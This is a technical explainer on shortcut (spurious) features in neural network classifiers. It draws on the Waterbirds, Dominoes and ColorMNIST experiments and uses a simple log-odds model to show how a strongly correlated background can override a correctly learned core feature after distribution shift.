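# Shortcut features and distribution shift: how a stronger correlate overrides what a model has correctly learned

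## What is a shortcut feature?

A shortcut feature is a property of an input that predicts the correct label in a machine-learning model's training data but does not determine that label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier (a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list) that seems to recognise cows. Most cows in photographs stand on grass, so the classifier can score well by detecting grass, but it fails on a cow on a beach. The grass is the shortcut feature, also called a shortcut or, in much of the literature, a "spurious feature", while the animal is the core feature, the property that determines the correct label both in training and in later use.

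The idea is older than machine learning. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, appeared to understand spoken questions, until investigators found that he was responding to slight changes in the questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see a face. Geirhos and colleagues add an anecdote, from a personal communication, about laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Their article brought together failures that researchers had studied under separate names, such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", and argued that many of them were symptoms of one problem. Its examples come from the image classifiers and language models of its time and are now dated, but its terms are still used.

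Which property is core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of sorting bird pictures. The scenery is a shortcut when the task is to sort them by type of bird, but when the task is to sort them by habitat, the scenery is the core feature and the bird is the shortcut. The survey also separates two kinds of correlation that a model can pick up. Some exist in the world, as when ducks spend their time on water, and others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

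### The Waterbirds dataset

To study shortcuts in a controlled setting, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs labeled with each bird's species and exact outline, cut out the birds, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Waterbirds include seabirds, such as albatrosses and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards. Every other species counts as a landbird.

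Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the waterbirds in the training set on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds. This percentage is called the correlation strength, and it is the share of training examples in which the shortcut points to the correct label. A gull is an agreeing example when it is shown over the sea and a conflicting example when it is shown in a bamboo forest, because the forest points to the wrong label. Combining the two labels with the two backgrounds gives four groups.

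| Group | Bird and background | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | agree | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | conflict | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | conflict | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | agree | 1,057 | 642 |

The counts follow the breakdown in *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such groups without human labels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four training numbers in an order that would make waterbirds on water the largest group. Both orders fit the 95% figure, but only the *ExMap* order matches the original description by Sagawa and colleagues, who state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land.

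So 4,555 of the 4,795 training images agree and 240 conflict. In the test set, by design, half the birds of each type appear on each background, which leaves enough conflicting images to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues could do this only because they made the pictures themselves. For their two other datasets, they had to use whatever examples of the rare groups the data contained. CelebA is a set of celebrity faces in which the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, and only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the model must classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which is common in the contradictions.

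Waterbirds is artificial, and a pasted bird is easier to reason about than most real inputs. But *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark.

### From an image to a logit

The image classifiers that researchers usually train on Waterbirds work in two stages. The first stage, the feature extractor, is a long stack of layers that converts the pixels into a list of numbers. Sagawa and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues both used ResNet-50, in which the list has 2,048 entries. These numbers are called internal features. The network computes them from the picture, whereas the core feature and the shortcut are properties of the picture itself. There may be no single entry for "bird" or "water", because information about either can be spread over many entries.

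The second stage is a single linear layer. For each label it multiplies every internal feature by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. The result is the logit for that label. With two labels only the difference between the two logits affects the answer, so one number is enough:

f(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈(x) + b

Here h₁(x) to h₂₀₄₈(x) are the internal features of image x, the w's are the weights, and b is the constant. If positive values of f stand for "waterbird", the network assigns that label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which makes f the label's log-odds. A logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of 2 gives about 88%. The margin is f for a waterbird and −f for a landbird, so it is positive when the network's answer is right and negative when it is wrong.

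Because the last layer is a sum, evidence from different parts of the picture can add up or cancel. A mallard's bill and feathers may raise f while the trees behind it lower it, and the answer depends on the total. An override is an error in which the core feature's contribution favours the correct label but is outweighed by the shortcut's contribution towards the wrong one.

### What ordinary training rewards

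Training sets all the weights, those in the feature extractor as well as those in the last layer. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The usual loss for two labels is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The loss is about 0.13 at a margin of 2 and about 2.13 at a margin of −2, so training pushes margins up, most strongly where they are negative.

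This formula depends only on the inputs, the labels and the network's outputs, not on how the network arrived at those outputs. If one network classifies by the feathers and another by the lake, and both produce the same margins on the training images, their losses are identical. The formula also contains no information about cause, so the average loss treats correlations the same way regardless of what produced them. In the survey's causal sketch of the natural case, for example, the bird's characteristics cause both its habitat and its label, so habitat and label are correlated even though neither causes the other.

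The conflicting examples are the only training data that could tell the two networks apart. On Waterbirds the average loss works out as

0.95 × (mean loss on agreeing images) + 0.05 × (mean loss on conflicting images)

so a network that uses the background alone is already right on 95% of the training set. Geirhos and colleagues write that a network cannot possibly infer the difference between the intended and the shortcut solution from the training data. That is strictly true of their own example, in which the correlation is perfect. At 95% the data do contain some evidence against the background, namely 240 images. It is weak evidence, though, because a large network can also fit those images one by one, by memorising them, without improving its general grasp of birds.

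Ordinary training can even favour the shortcut, because a model that relies on it can have lower training error than one that uses the relevant feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) illustrates this with a small diagram of points that have one relevant and one irrelevant feature, both correlated with the class in training. A model that relies on the irrelevant feature gets every training point right, while a model that uses the relevant feature gets two wrong. In the test data, the irrelevant feature's correlation with the class reverses, so the first model gets every point wrong and the second gets every point right.

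By the same logic, their formal definition counts a feature as spurious if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none in deployment. This is narrower than the usage in most of the literature. In Waterbirds, the species fully determines the label, so the background would add nothing for a network that could identify every bird perfectly, and it would not be spurious under the strict definition. In practice the background helps, presumably because some birds are small, blurred or half hidden. Under the survey's definition, any correlation between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task is spurious, however strong, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. This broader definition is more natural for Waterbirds.

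Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise loss on the group where it is currently highest, which gives the 56 waterbirds on land as much potential influence as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Unlike ordinary training, this method requires someone to identify the shortcut and sort the training images by it beforehand.

### The shift that matters, and how to measure it

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, the new images may come from a worse camera or include a species that was not in the training set. A shift exposes a shortcut when the relationship between the shortcut and the label changes while the relationship between the core feature and the label stays the same. In the Waterbirds dataset, a mallard is a waterbird whatever the background, but the share of waterbirds pictured in front of water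 falls from 95% in the training set to 50% in the test set.

Sagawa and colleagues make this precise by treating the data as a mixture of groups whose proportions can change, while the kind of pictures within each group stays the same. Accuracy on any mixture is a weighted average of the accuracies on the groups, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any single group. This guarantee holds however the proportions change, but it does not cover worse cameras or new species.

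A rule that uses only the background is right on all agreeing images and wrong on all conflicting ones. Its average accuracy is 95% when the groups are weighted by their training proportions and 50% on the balanced test set, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The choice of average matters when reading published results, because Sagawa and colleagues weight their test averages by the training proportions, and later work on Waterbirds often does the same. Sagawa and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 97% on this dataset but a worst-group accuracy of 60%.

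### Overfitting and data leakage

Shortcuts are easily mistaken for overfitting. A model overfits when it does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples from the same source. The usual check is to test it on a random part of the data held out from training. A model that follows a shortcut passes this test because the held-out data contain the same correlation, and it fails only after a distribution shift. Geirhos and colleagues base their taxonomy on this difference.

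A small network trained to tell stars from moons provides an example of a shortcut feature. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to that of random guessing when position was no longer linked to shape. At least three rules would have worked on the pictures with the original arrangement: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

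In real networks the two faults can occur together. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified nearly every training image correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land, but still did badly on new images of waterbirds on land. The networks had overfitted on that group but not on average, so a test that reports only the average would not reveal the problem.

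Data leakage is a flaw in how someone assembled the data or the test, which gives the model information it could not have in real use. For example, the same photograph may appear in both the training and test sets, or the file name may contain the label. Removing the duplicates or the file names fixes the test and lowers the inflated score. A shortcut can arise without such a mistake. The background of a bird photograph is a legitimate part of the picture and will also be there in use, and its correlation with the label remains after a clean random split. The distinction is less clear in some cases. A signature that appears only on waterbird pictures is an accident of collection, much like a leaked file name, but a model can use it in the same way as it uses a lake.

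Suppose a network classifies a mallard in a forest as a landbird. We can't tell from the error alone whether the network ever learned what a mallard looks like. It may have had only the background to use, or it may have learned to recognize the bird, in which case we need to explain why the trees influenced its answer more. In either case, the people about to deploy the network would want to know about the problem beforehand, and they can't detect it from a high score on an ordinary test.

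## Does a model that follows a shortcut still learn the core feature?

Researchers can check whether a network has learned what a mallard looks like by removing the forest background and testing it again. Kirichenko and colleagues did this in 2022, and their experiments are the main source of the claim that a network can learn the core feature well and still answer by the shortcut. Two papers from 2020 had suggested the opposite, since their networks did not use a perfectly good feature. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two sets of experiments cover different conditions.

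### Birds on a grey background

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds. One version kept the usual 95% correlation between background and bird, and another raised it to 100% by dropping every conflicting image. In a balanced version, the background did not predict the bird, and in another version, every bird appeared on plain grey. They then tested each network on ordinary balanced images and on the same birds against grey.

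| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (50% correlation) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% correlation | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained at 100% correlation saw waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, and its accuracy in its worst group was below 40%. With the same weights, it scored 94% on birds against grey backgrounds, within two points of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. Its last layer must therefore have already given the bird enough weight to classify by, and the background must have outweighed the bird in the first test.

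Part of the gain comes from the grey pictures being easier, since the balanced network also gained about three points even though it had no reason to follow the background. This explains only a small part of the 20-point gain at 95% and the 56-point gain at 100%. The network in the bottom row was trained only on grey pictures, so it cannot have learned any link between water and waterbirds, yet it scored about the same on normal pictures as the network trained at 95%. An unfamiliar background can evidently lower a score as much as a misleading one, so a low score on normal pictures does not prove that a network follows a shortcut.

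The grey background can't explain the high scores. It is the same in every picture, so it could bias the model towards one label but couldn't help it tell waterbirds from landbirds. If the model ignored the bird, it would score close to zero on one of the two types.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird became the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% at a correlation of 95% and 36.1% at 100%. Removing the birds from the test pictures raised it to 93.1% and 92.7%, respectively. The errors on the standard task therefore do not come from a general preference for backgrounds, since here the network relied on the bird when it should have relied on the background.

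An important limit of these results is that the networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, as is usual on Waterbirds. In a separate experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer for the bird task, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. A network trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached 6.9%, and refitting its last layer raised this only to 53.9%. The networks therefore probably had much of their knowledge about birds before they saw any Waterbirds images. The grey-background test shows that training on a strong correlation need not destroy a core feature that the network already has, but it is weaker evidence that a network without that feature would learn it from such training.

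### Stacked images and the decoding test

Better evidence for that comes from Dominoes, a set of experiments in which Kirichenko and colleagues trained models from random weights. Each picture has one small image above another. The top image is a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. The bottom image is harder to classify and, depending on the version of the experiment, shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom image determines the label, and the top image is the shortcut, with a correlation strength of 95%, 99% or 100%.

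At 100%, the networks relied only on the top digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Blacking out the top half is the equivalent of the grey background here, but Kirichenko and colleagues warn that a blank patch may itself act as a cue. A 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so an empty patch may look more like a 1 to the network. The network would then lean towards that label in every picture and score badly on pictures with the other label, even if its internal features contained plenty of information about the bottom half. A blank patch can therefore hide a feature the network has learned, though it can't produce a high worst-group score on its own.

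They therefore tested whether the core feature could be decoded from the network's internal features. They kept the trained network fixed and fitted a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to predict the class of the bottom half from the features that feed the last layer. They fitted it on balanced data, in which the top half did not predict the label, and then measured its worst-group accuracy on new pictures. This amounts to refitting the last layer, but they did it to measure what the network had learned rather than to repair the model.

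At 95% and 99%, the decoded accuracy in all three versions was close to the best that could be expected, which is the accuracy of a network trained and tested with the top half blacked out. At 100%, the decoded accuracy was still high for the digits and the clothes, but low for the cars and trucks.

Decoded accuracy could also be high because features that separate a 0 from a 1 respond to strokes and curves, which may help separate a 7 from a 9. To measure this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digit alone and decoded the bottom half. Decoding accuracy was 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles. At correlations of 95% and 99%, networks trained on both halves did better on all three, so they must have learned something about the bottom half. At 100%, they did better only on the digits, where they reached 99%. For clothes, their features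 were about as good as those of a network trained only on zeros and ones. So in Dominoes, the only evidence that networks learn the core feature even under a perfect correlation comes from one pair of handwritten digits.

ColorMNIST has five labels, each covering two digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). In training, most images for each label appear in that label's own colour. The digit is the core feature and the colour is the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network at several strengths of the correlation between colour and label, then refitted its last layer on digits with random colours.

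| Correlation strength | Ordinary training | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.995 | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 77.3% |

All accuracies here are for the worst group, averaged over three runs. With no correlation between colour and label, ordinary training reached 94.5%. With a correlation of 0.995, one training image in 200 had an unexpected colour, and the network's accuracy was 0%, well below the 20% that random guessing would give. Yet its internal features still supported an accuracy of 80.4%.

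The right-hand column also falls. Up to a correlation of 0.95, the refitted networks lose less than three points compared with the network trained without a correlation. Above that, they lose 14 to 17 points, and no choice of weights in the last layer seems to recover them, because the internal features have become worse at telling the digits apart. It is also uncertain how much of the 77.3% at a perfect correlation reflects learning about digits. The Dominoes control shows that features learned for one purpose can serve another, so the features of a network that has learned only to detect colour might still contain a good deal of information about shape.

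Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same kind of decoding on several image and language tasks. They found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from methods designed to resist shortcuts. The network's architecture and pretraining made a large difference, which fits the ImageNet result on Waterbirds.

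### Networks that make no use of the core feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) introduced the Dominoes design in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* and drew a much bleaker conclusion from it. In their pictures, every car came with a 0 and every truck with a 1. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. To see which half the networks trained on the full pictures relied on, they randomised one half at a time across the test pictures, so that it no longer matched the label. Randomising the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while randomising the vehicles left accuracy unchanged and had no visible effect on the logits. Shah and colleagues found this in four different architectures and called it extreme simplicity bias.

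Using artificial data, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by the number of cuts a classifier needs to separate the two labels. A linear feature is positive for one label and negative for the other, so it needs only one cut. In a "slab" feature, the labels alternate across several regions of the number line, so it needs several cuts. When a network was given one linear feature and 249 slab features, all perfectly predictive, it used only the linear one. With the linear feature removed, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and classified perfectly, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

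Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the earlier work on stacked images covered only a correlation of 100%. This is true of the images, but in one of the artificial datasets the linear feature was right for only 95% of the examples, while every slab feature was right for all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature, and their test accuracy stayed at about 95%. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised many of the examples on which the linear feature failed. A large network can also memorise the conflicting images in Waterbirds.

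Randomising a feature shows whether the output depends on it, but not whether the hidden layers represent it. Shah and colleagues answered part of this second question with a proof about a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one slab feature with three regions, and noise. After a few steps of training, the network classifies almost perfectly. The weights on the linear feature have grown to roughly √d times those on the slab feature, where d is the number of inputs, while the weights on the slab feature have hardly moved from their random starting values. In this setting the network has not learned the slab feature at all, so there is no learned slab feature for the linear one to outweigh.

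In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, and tested how well a decoder could read each feature from the networks before and after training. In one experiment, shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly. After training, the decoder could read colour almost without error, but shape much less well. In some layers, it read shape less well than it had from an untrained network of the same architecture, so training had removed information about a feature that predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matches how easily a decoder could read these features from an untrained network.

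A second experiment used strings of 32 binary digits instead of pictures. One half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two digits, which records whether they differ. Neither digit predicts anything alone, so the network has to combine them. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. Neither feature fully determined the label, so neither was strictly core, but the hard one predicted it better. Hermann and Lampinen found that the network still preferred the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

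The hard feature could be decoded reliably only when the network was using it. A decoder with a hidden layer did little better than a linear one. Single digits from the same half of the string could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature but had not computed it.

### How far the two sides conflict

The experiments mostly agree where they overlap. On cars and trucks at a correlation of 100%, Shah and colleagues found that the model did not use the vehicle, and Kirichenko and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 0% and weak decoding of the vehicle. The good decoding results for vehicles come from correlations of 95% and 99%, which Shah and colleagues did not test on images.

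Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments fit the same pattern, although Kirichenko and colleagues cite that paper among the findings that theirs contradict. The models lost shape information when both features predicted the label perfectly. In another experiment, where one feature predicted the label perfectly and the other matched it at most 90% of the time, training always made the perfect predictor more decodable, unless it was already fully decodable. A few examples in which the features conflict seem to make a large difference, at least for images.

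The results on artificial data are harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. The shortcut there was imperfect, so some examples conflicted with it, yet the networks still did not learn or use the better feature. Kirichenko and colleagues summarise their own results as showing that the core feature is decodable if the correlation is below 100% or if the complexity gap is smaller than the one between digits and vehicles. This describes their images well, but the slab and XOR experiments are counterexamples to it as a general rule.

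The amount of data may explain some of the difference. The XOR networks had only 256 training examples. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on similar artificial features but used new examples throughout. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. Results were worse with a limited dataset, and their analysis suggests that a very small network may never learn the core feature because the shortcut takes up part of its capacity.

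*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network with an XOR core feature and a linear shortcut. In this network, the shortcut competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it, and it inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is at its maximum. The paper also notes that the assumption that networks learn both features still lacks a theoretical justification. The support for it is so far experimental, and is strongest for images, imperfect correlations and pretrained networks.

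### Why a decodable feature may go unused

Even if a new classifier can decode a feature from a network's activations, the network's own output may still not depend on that feature. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with sentence pairs from MultiNLI. They trained networks only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then fitted a separate classifier to recover the tense of new sentences from each network's activations. For one simple network, the classifier was 82.2% accurate, compared with 82.4% when the same network was trained on sentences of mixed tense. Guessing would give 50%.

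Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings and trained on the full dataset, the accuracy for tense dropped to between 60% and 63%. This closely parallels the case of Waterbirds and ImageNet, because a decoder finds whatever is in the activations, including what the network learned earlier for another purpose.

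A more direct test is to change the feature inside the network and see whether the output changes. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state. A linear decoder could recover the pendulum's energy from the activations almost perfectly. But when they replaced the part of the activations that encoded energy with the corresponding part from a different state, the network's prediction did not change to match the new energy. They then fitted a new output to the same fixed activations to predict the pendulum's turning point, which depends on energy. This output tracked the replaced value, with a correlation of 0.97.

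Refitting the last layer of a classifier can have the same effect, because the new layer can use information that the original one may not have used. Liao and Cao acknowledge that the pendulum test can understate how much a network relies on a feature if the network holds several copies of it and only one is overwritten. Still, their measure of use closely tracked accuracy under distribution shift in a group of models where decodability could not, because the right feature was perfectly decodable from all of them.

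A model can also use a feature that a decoder detects poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in pictures. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although a decoder found little information about the count there. In the final layer, the activations at those positions carried the count clearly, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

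### Three cases to keep apart

When a network calls a mallard in a forest a landbird, it may have learned the core feature but given the shortcut more weight. The best evidence for this is that the network's own output becomes correct once the shortcut is removed, as happened with the grey backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's logit for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone, which is consistent with this explanation. Decoding is weaker evidence of an override. In the Dominoes pictures with a 7 or a 9, the core feature was decodable at 99% under a perfect correlation, but the answers followed the top digit alone. Decoding cannot show whether the core feature contributed a little to those answers or nothing at all.

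The network may instead have learned the core feature poorly. In that case, refitting the last layer improves its accuracy, but it still does clearly worse than a network trained without the shortcut, as in ColorMNIST at a correlation of 0.995. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) treats losing core information and learning the shortcut as separate processes. The shortcut can also override a poorly learned core feature, since a weak contribution from that feature is easier to outweigh.

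The network may instead never have learned the core feature. A decoder fitted to it then does no better than one fitted to an untrained network or to a network trained on the shortcut alone. The network trained on cars and trucks at a correlation of 100% comes close to this, with a decoded accuracy comparable to the 61.4% from a network trained only on zeros and ones. Refitting the last layer can't add the missing feature, so the network has to learn it from data in which the digit no longer reveals the label.

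## How does the shortcut outweigh the core feature, and why does accuracy collapse?

A network that has learned to recognise mallards may still classify one in a forest as a landbird, either because it ignores the bird when the background is informative or because it counts both. To examine this, Kirichenko and colleagues gave a network trained on Waterbirds three versions of each test picture: the full picture, the bird on grey, and the background without the bird. The logit for the full picture was close to the sum of the logits for the other two. They call this logit additivity, and they conclude that the network computes the two features almost independently and adds them in its last layer.

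On this account, the bird and the background affect the "waterbird" logit almost independently. A mallard's feathers raise it by about as much in a forest as on a lake, and trees lower it by about as much whether or not a mallard is present.

The network's design does not guarantee this additivity. Although the last layer is a sum, the features it adds up come from many nonlinear layers, and some could respond to a duck on water quite differently from a duck and water shown separately. Additivity is therefore an empirical finding, supported by scatter plots from one dataset of images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In the same plots, the bird-only logits correlated more strongly with the full-image logits than the background-only logits did. So across the test set as a whole, the bird had more influence than the background, even though the background decided some of the answers.

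A test with a different classifier supports the same conclusion. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) compares accuracy on 1,000 full Waterbirds test pictures with accuracy on the same pictures after everything but the foreground is replaced with the image's mean colour. Restoring the background raised accuracy from about 89% to 98% in both groups where the background matched the bird. In the two groups where it conflicted, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 70.5% and from 84.1% to 77.0%. This pattern would be expected if the background pushed the logit toward the correct class in the matching groups and away from it in the conflicting ones. The foreground masks came from the classifier's own preprocessing, so they may have included some background or missed part of a bird.

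### A model with two contributions

Additivity makes it possible to work out the consequences of a shortcut with very little mathematics. Let c be the core feature's contribution to the margin and w the shortcut's. The shortcut adds w when it agrees with the label and subtracts w when it conflicts:

margin on an agreeing example = c + w

margin on a conflicting example = c − w

Suppose a mallard adds 2 to the margin in every picture, while the background adds 2.94 on a lake and subtracts 2.94 in a forest. On a lake, the margin is 4.94, and the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 99.3%. In a forest, the margin is −0.94, and the probability falls to 28%.

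In these terms, an override is a conflicting example with c between 0 and w. If c is greater than w, the core feature outweighs the background and the network answers correctly. If c is below 0, the bird itself looks more like the wrong type, so the network would have been wrong even without any background.

Birds vary in how easy they are to recognise, so c varies from picture to picture. Let it follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Accuracy is the probability that the margin is positive:

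accuracy on agreeing examples = Φ((m + w)/s)

accuracy on conflicting examples = Φ((m − w)/s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84.1%. If a share q of the examples conflict, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × Φ((m + w)/s) + q × Φ((m − w)/s)

For a fixed network, this is a straight line in q. As q rises, the network is shown more of the pictures it was already bad at, even during training, but it gets no worse at each kind of picture.

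The model assumes two equally common labels and a shortcut of the same strength in every picture. It also assumes that the two cues are independent given the label, meaning that waterbirds on land are no harder to recognise than those on water. Waterbirds nearly meets this condition because its makers assigned backgrounds according to the label.

The normal distribution is a simplification, but it has some support. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) notes that if a group's internal features are jointly normal, its logits are normal too, because the last layer takes a weighted sum of the features. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) plotted the margins of trained networks on five datasets and found that many resembled normal or skewed normal distributions. On Waterbirds, the worst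 group's margins were more spread out than those of the other groups and had a longer tail on the wrong side, so the model's exact percentages are not reliable predictions for real networks.

### When the shortcut deserves its weight

An ideal learner classifying blurry birds gives each cue the weight that the training data justify. For the background, that weight depends on how strongly it correlates with the label. If the background matches the label in 95% of the training examples, the odds that it points to the correct label are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, so its log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Qiu and colleagues prove that this is the logit with the lowest expected loss for a model that can use only the shortcut.

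A learner that has both the core feature and the shortcut should add their log-odds. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) derives this rule for cues that are independent given the label. When the labels are not equally common, the rule also subtracts the label's own log-odds, because each cue's log-odds already include them. In Waterbirds, fewer than a quarter of the training birds are waterbirds, so the log-odds of "waterbird" start at −1.20. The background shifts them by 2.94, up to 1.75 for water and down to −4.13 for land. An ideal learner would therefore need stronger evidence from the bird to identify a mallard in a forest than to identify a sparrow on a lake.

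Suppose the labels are equally common and a blurry bird's contribution to the log-odds of the correct label is normally distributed with mean m = 2 and standard deviation s = 2. The variance must be twice the mean for the contribution to be a correct log-odds. Using the bird alone, the learner classifies Φ(1) = 84.1% of the pictures correctly. When it also uses the background, it classifies 99.3% correctly where the background agrees with the bird and 31.8% where they conflict. Its overall accuracy falls from 96.0% when 5% of the pictures conflict, as in training, to 65.6% when 50% do and 35.2% when 95% do.

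The learner gets 68.2% of the conflicting pictures wrong. In 15.9% of the conflicting pictures, the bird alone would also have led to the wrong answer. The other 52.3% are overrides, in which the bird alone would have led to the right answer but the background changed it.

Using the background is still the best policy on data like the training set. On pictures where the bird and background agree, it raises accuracy 15.2 points above what the bird alone would give. When 5% of pictures conflict, this adds 14.4 points to overall accuracy, while the cases where the background overrides the bird lower it by only 2.6. If more than about 22.5% of the pictures conflicted, a learner that ignored the background would do better.

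A stronger correlation makes the same ideal learner look better in training and fail more completely on conflicting pictures:

| Correlation strength | Justified weight w | Accuracy at the training mix | Accuracy on conflicting pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 88.8% | 62.1% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 93.0% | 46.1% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 96.0% | 31.8% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99.0% | 9.7% |
| 99.5% | 5.29 | 99.5% | 5.0% |

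The evidence from the bird is the same in every row. At a correlation of 100%, the justified weight on the background is infinite, because the training data contains no counterexamples.

The weight that was right for the training data becomes wrong when the data change. If half the pictures conflict, the background carries no information and its justified weight is 0. If 95% conflict, the justified weight is −2.94, so a learner should treat a forest as evidence for a waterbird. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a similar model where the shortcut is also normally distributed. The best linear classifier for the agreeing examples gives the shortcut a positive weight, and the best one for the conflicting examples gives it an equally large negative weight.

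*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports an experiment in which the core feature was a single binary cue that was right 75% of the time. The shortcut was right 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in another, and only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 9.9%. If the two training sets are the same size, the shortcut is right 82.5% of the time across the training data and has log-odds of 1.55, against 1.10 for the core feature. Neither cue varies in strength, so the model follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree, and its test accuracy equals the shortcut's 10%. A network that relied only on the core feature would have scored 75%, and one that reversed its use of the shortcut could have reached 90%.

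### When training gives the shortcut too much weight

Now suppose the birds are clear, with m = 8 and s = 4, so that a network using the bird alone would be right 97.7% of the time. The background still agrees with the label in 95% of the training pictures, so its justified weight is still 2.94. This does little harm, because most birds contribute far more than 2.94. Accuracy on conflicting pictures is 89.7%, and overrides account for only 8 percentage points of the error rate.

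If training instead gives the background a weight of 8.83, three times what is justified, accuracy on conflicting pictures falls to 41.7%. Overrides account for 56 of the 58 percentage points of error.

| Classifier | Bird alone | Conflicting pictures | 5% conflict | 50% conflict | 95% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry birds, justified weight | 84.1% | 31.8% | 96.0% | 65.6% | 35.2% |
| Clear birds, justified weight | 97.7% | 89.7% | 99.2% | 94.7% | 90.2% |
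| Clear birds, three times the justified weight | 97.7% | 41.7% | 97.1% | 70.9% | 44.7% |

A shortcut is rationally weighted if its contribution matches the log-odds that the training data support, and overweighted if its contribution is larger. Both kinds of weighting can cause failure after a shift. When 5% of the pictures are conflicting, the rational learner with blurry birds scores 96.0% and the overweighted network with clear birds scores 97.1%, so average accuracy barely distinguishes them. The two networks with clear birds differ by only 2.1 points in average accuracy, but by 48 points on the conflicting pictures.

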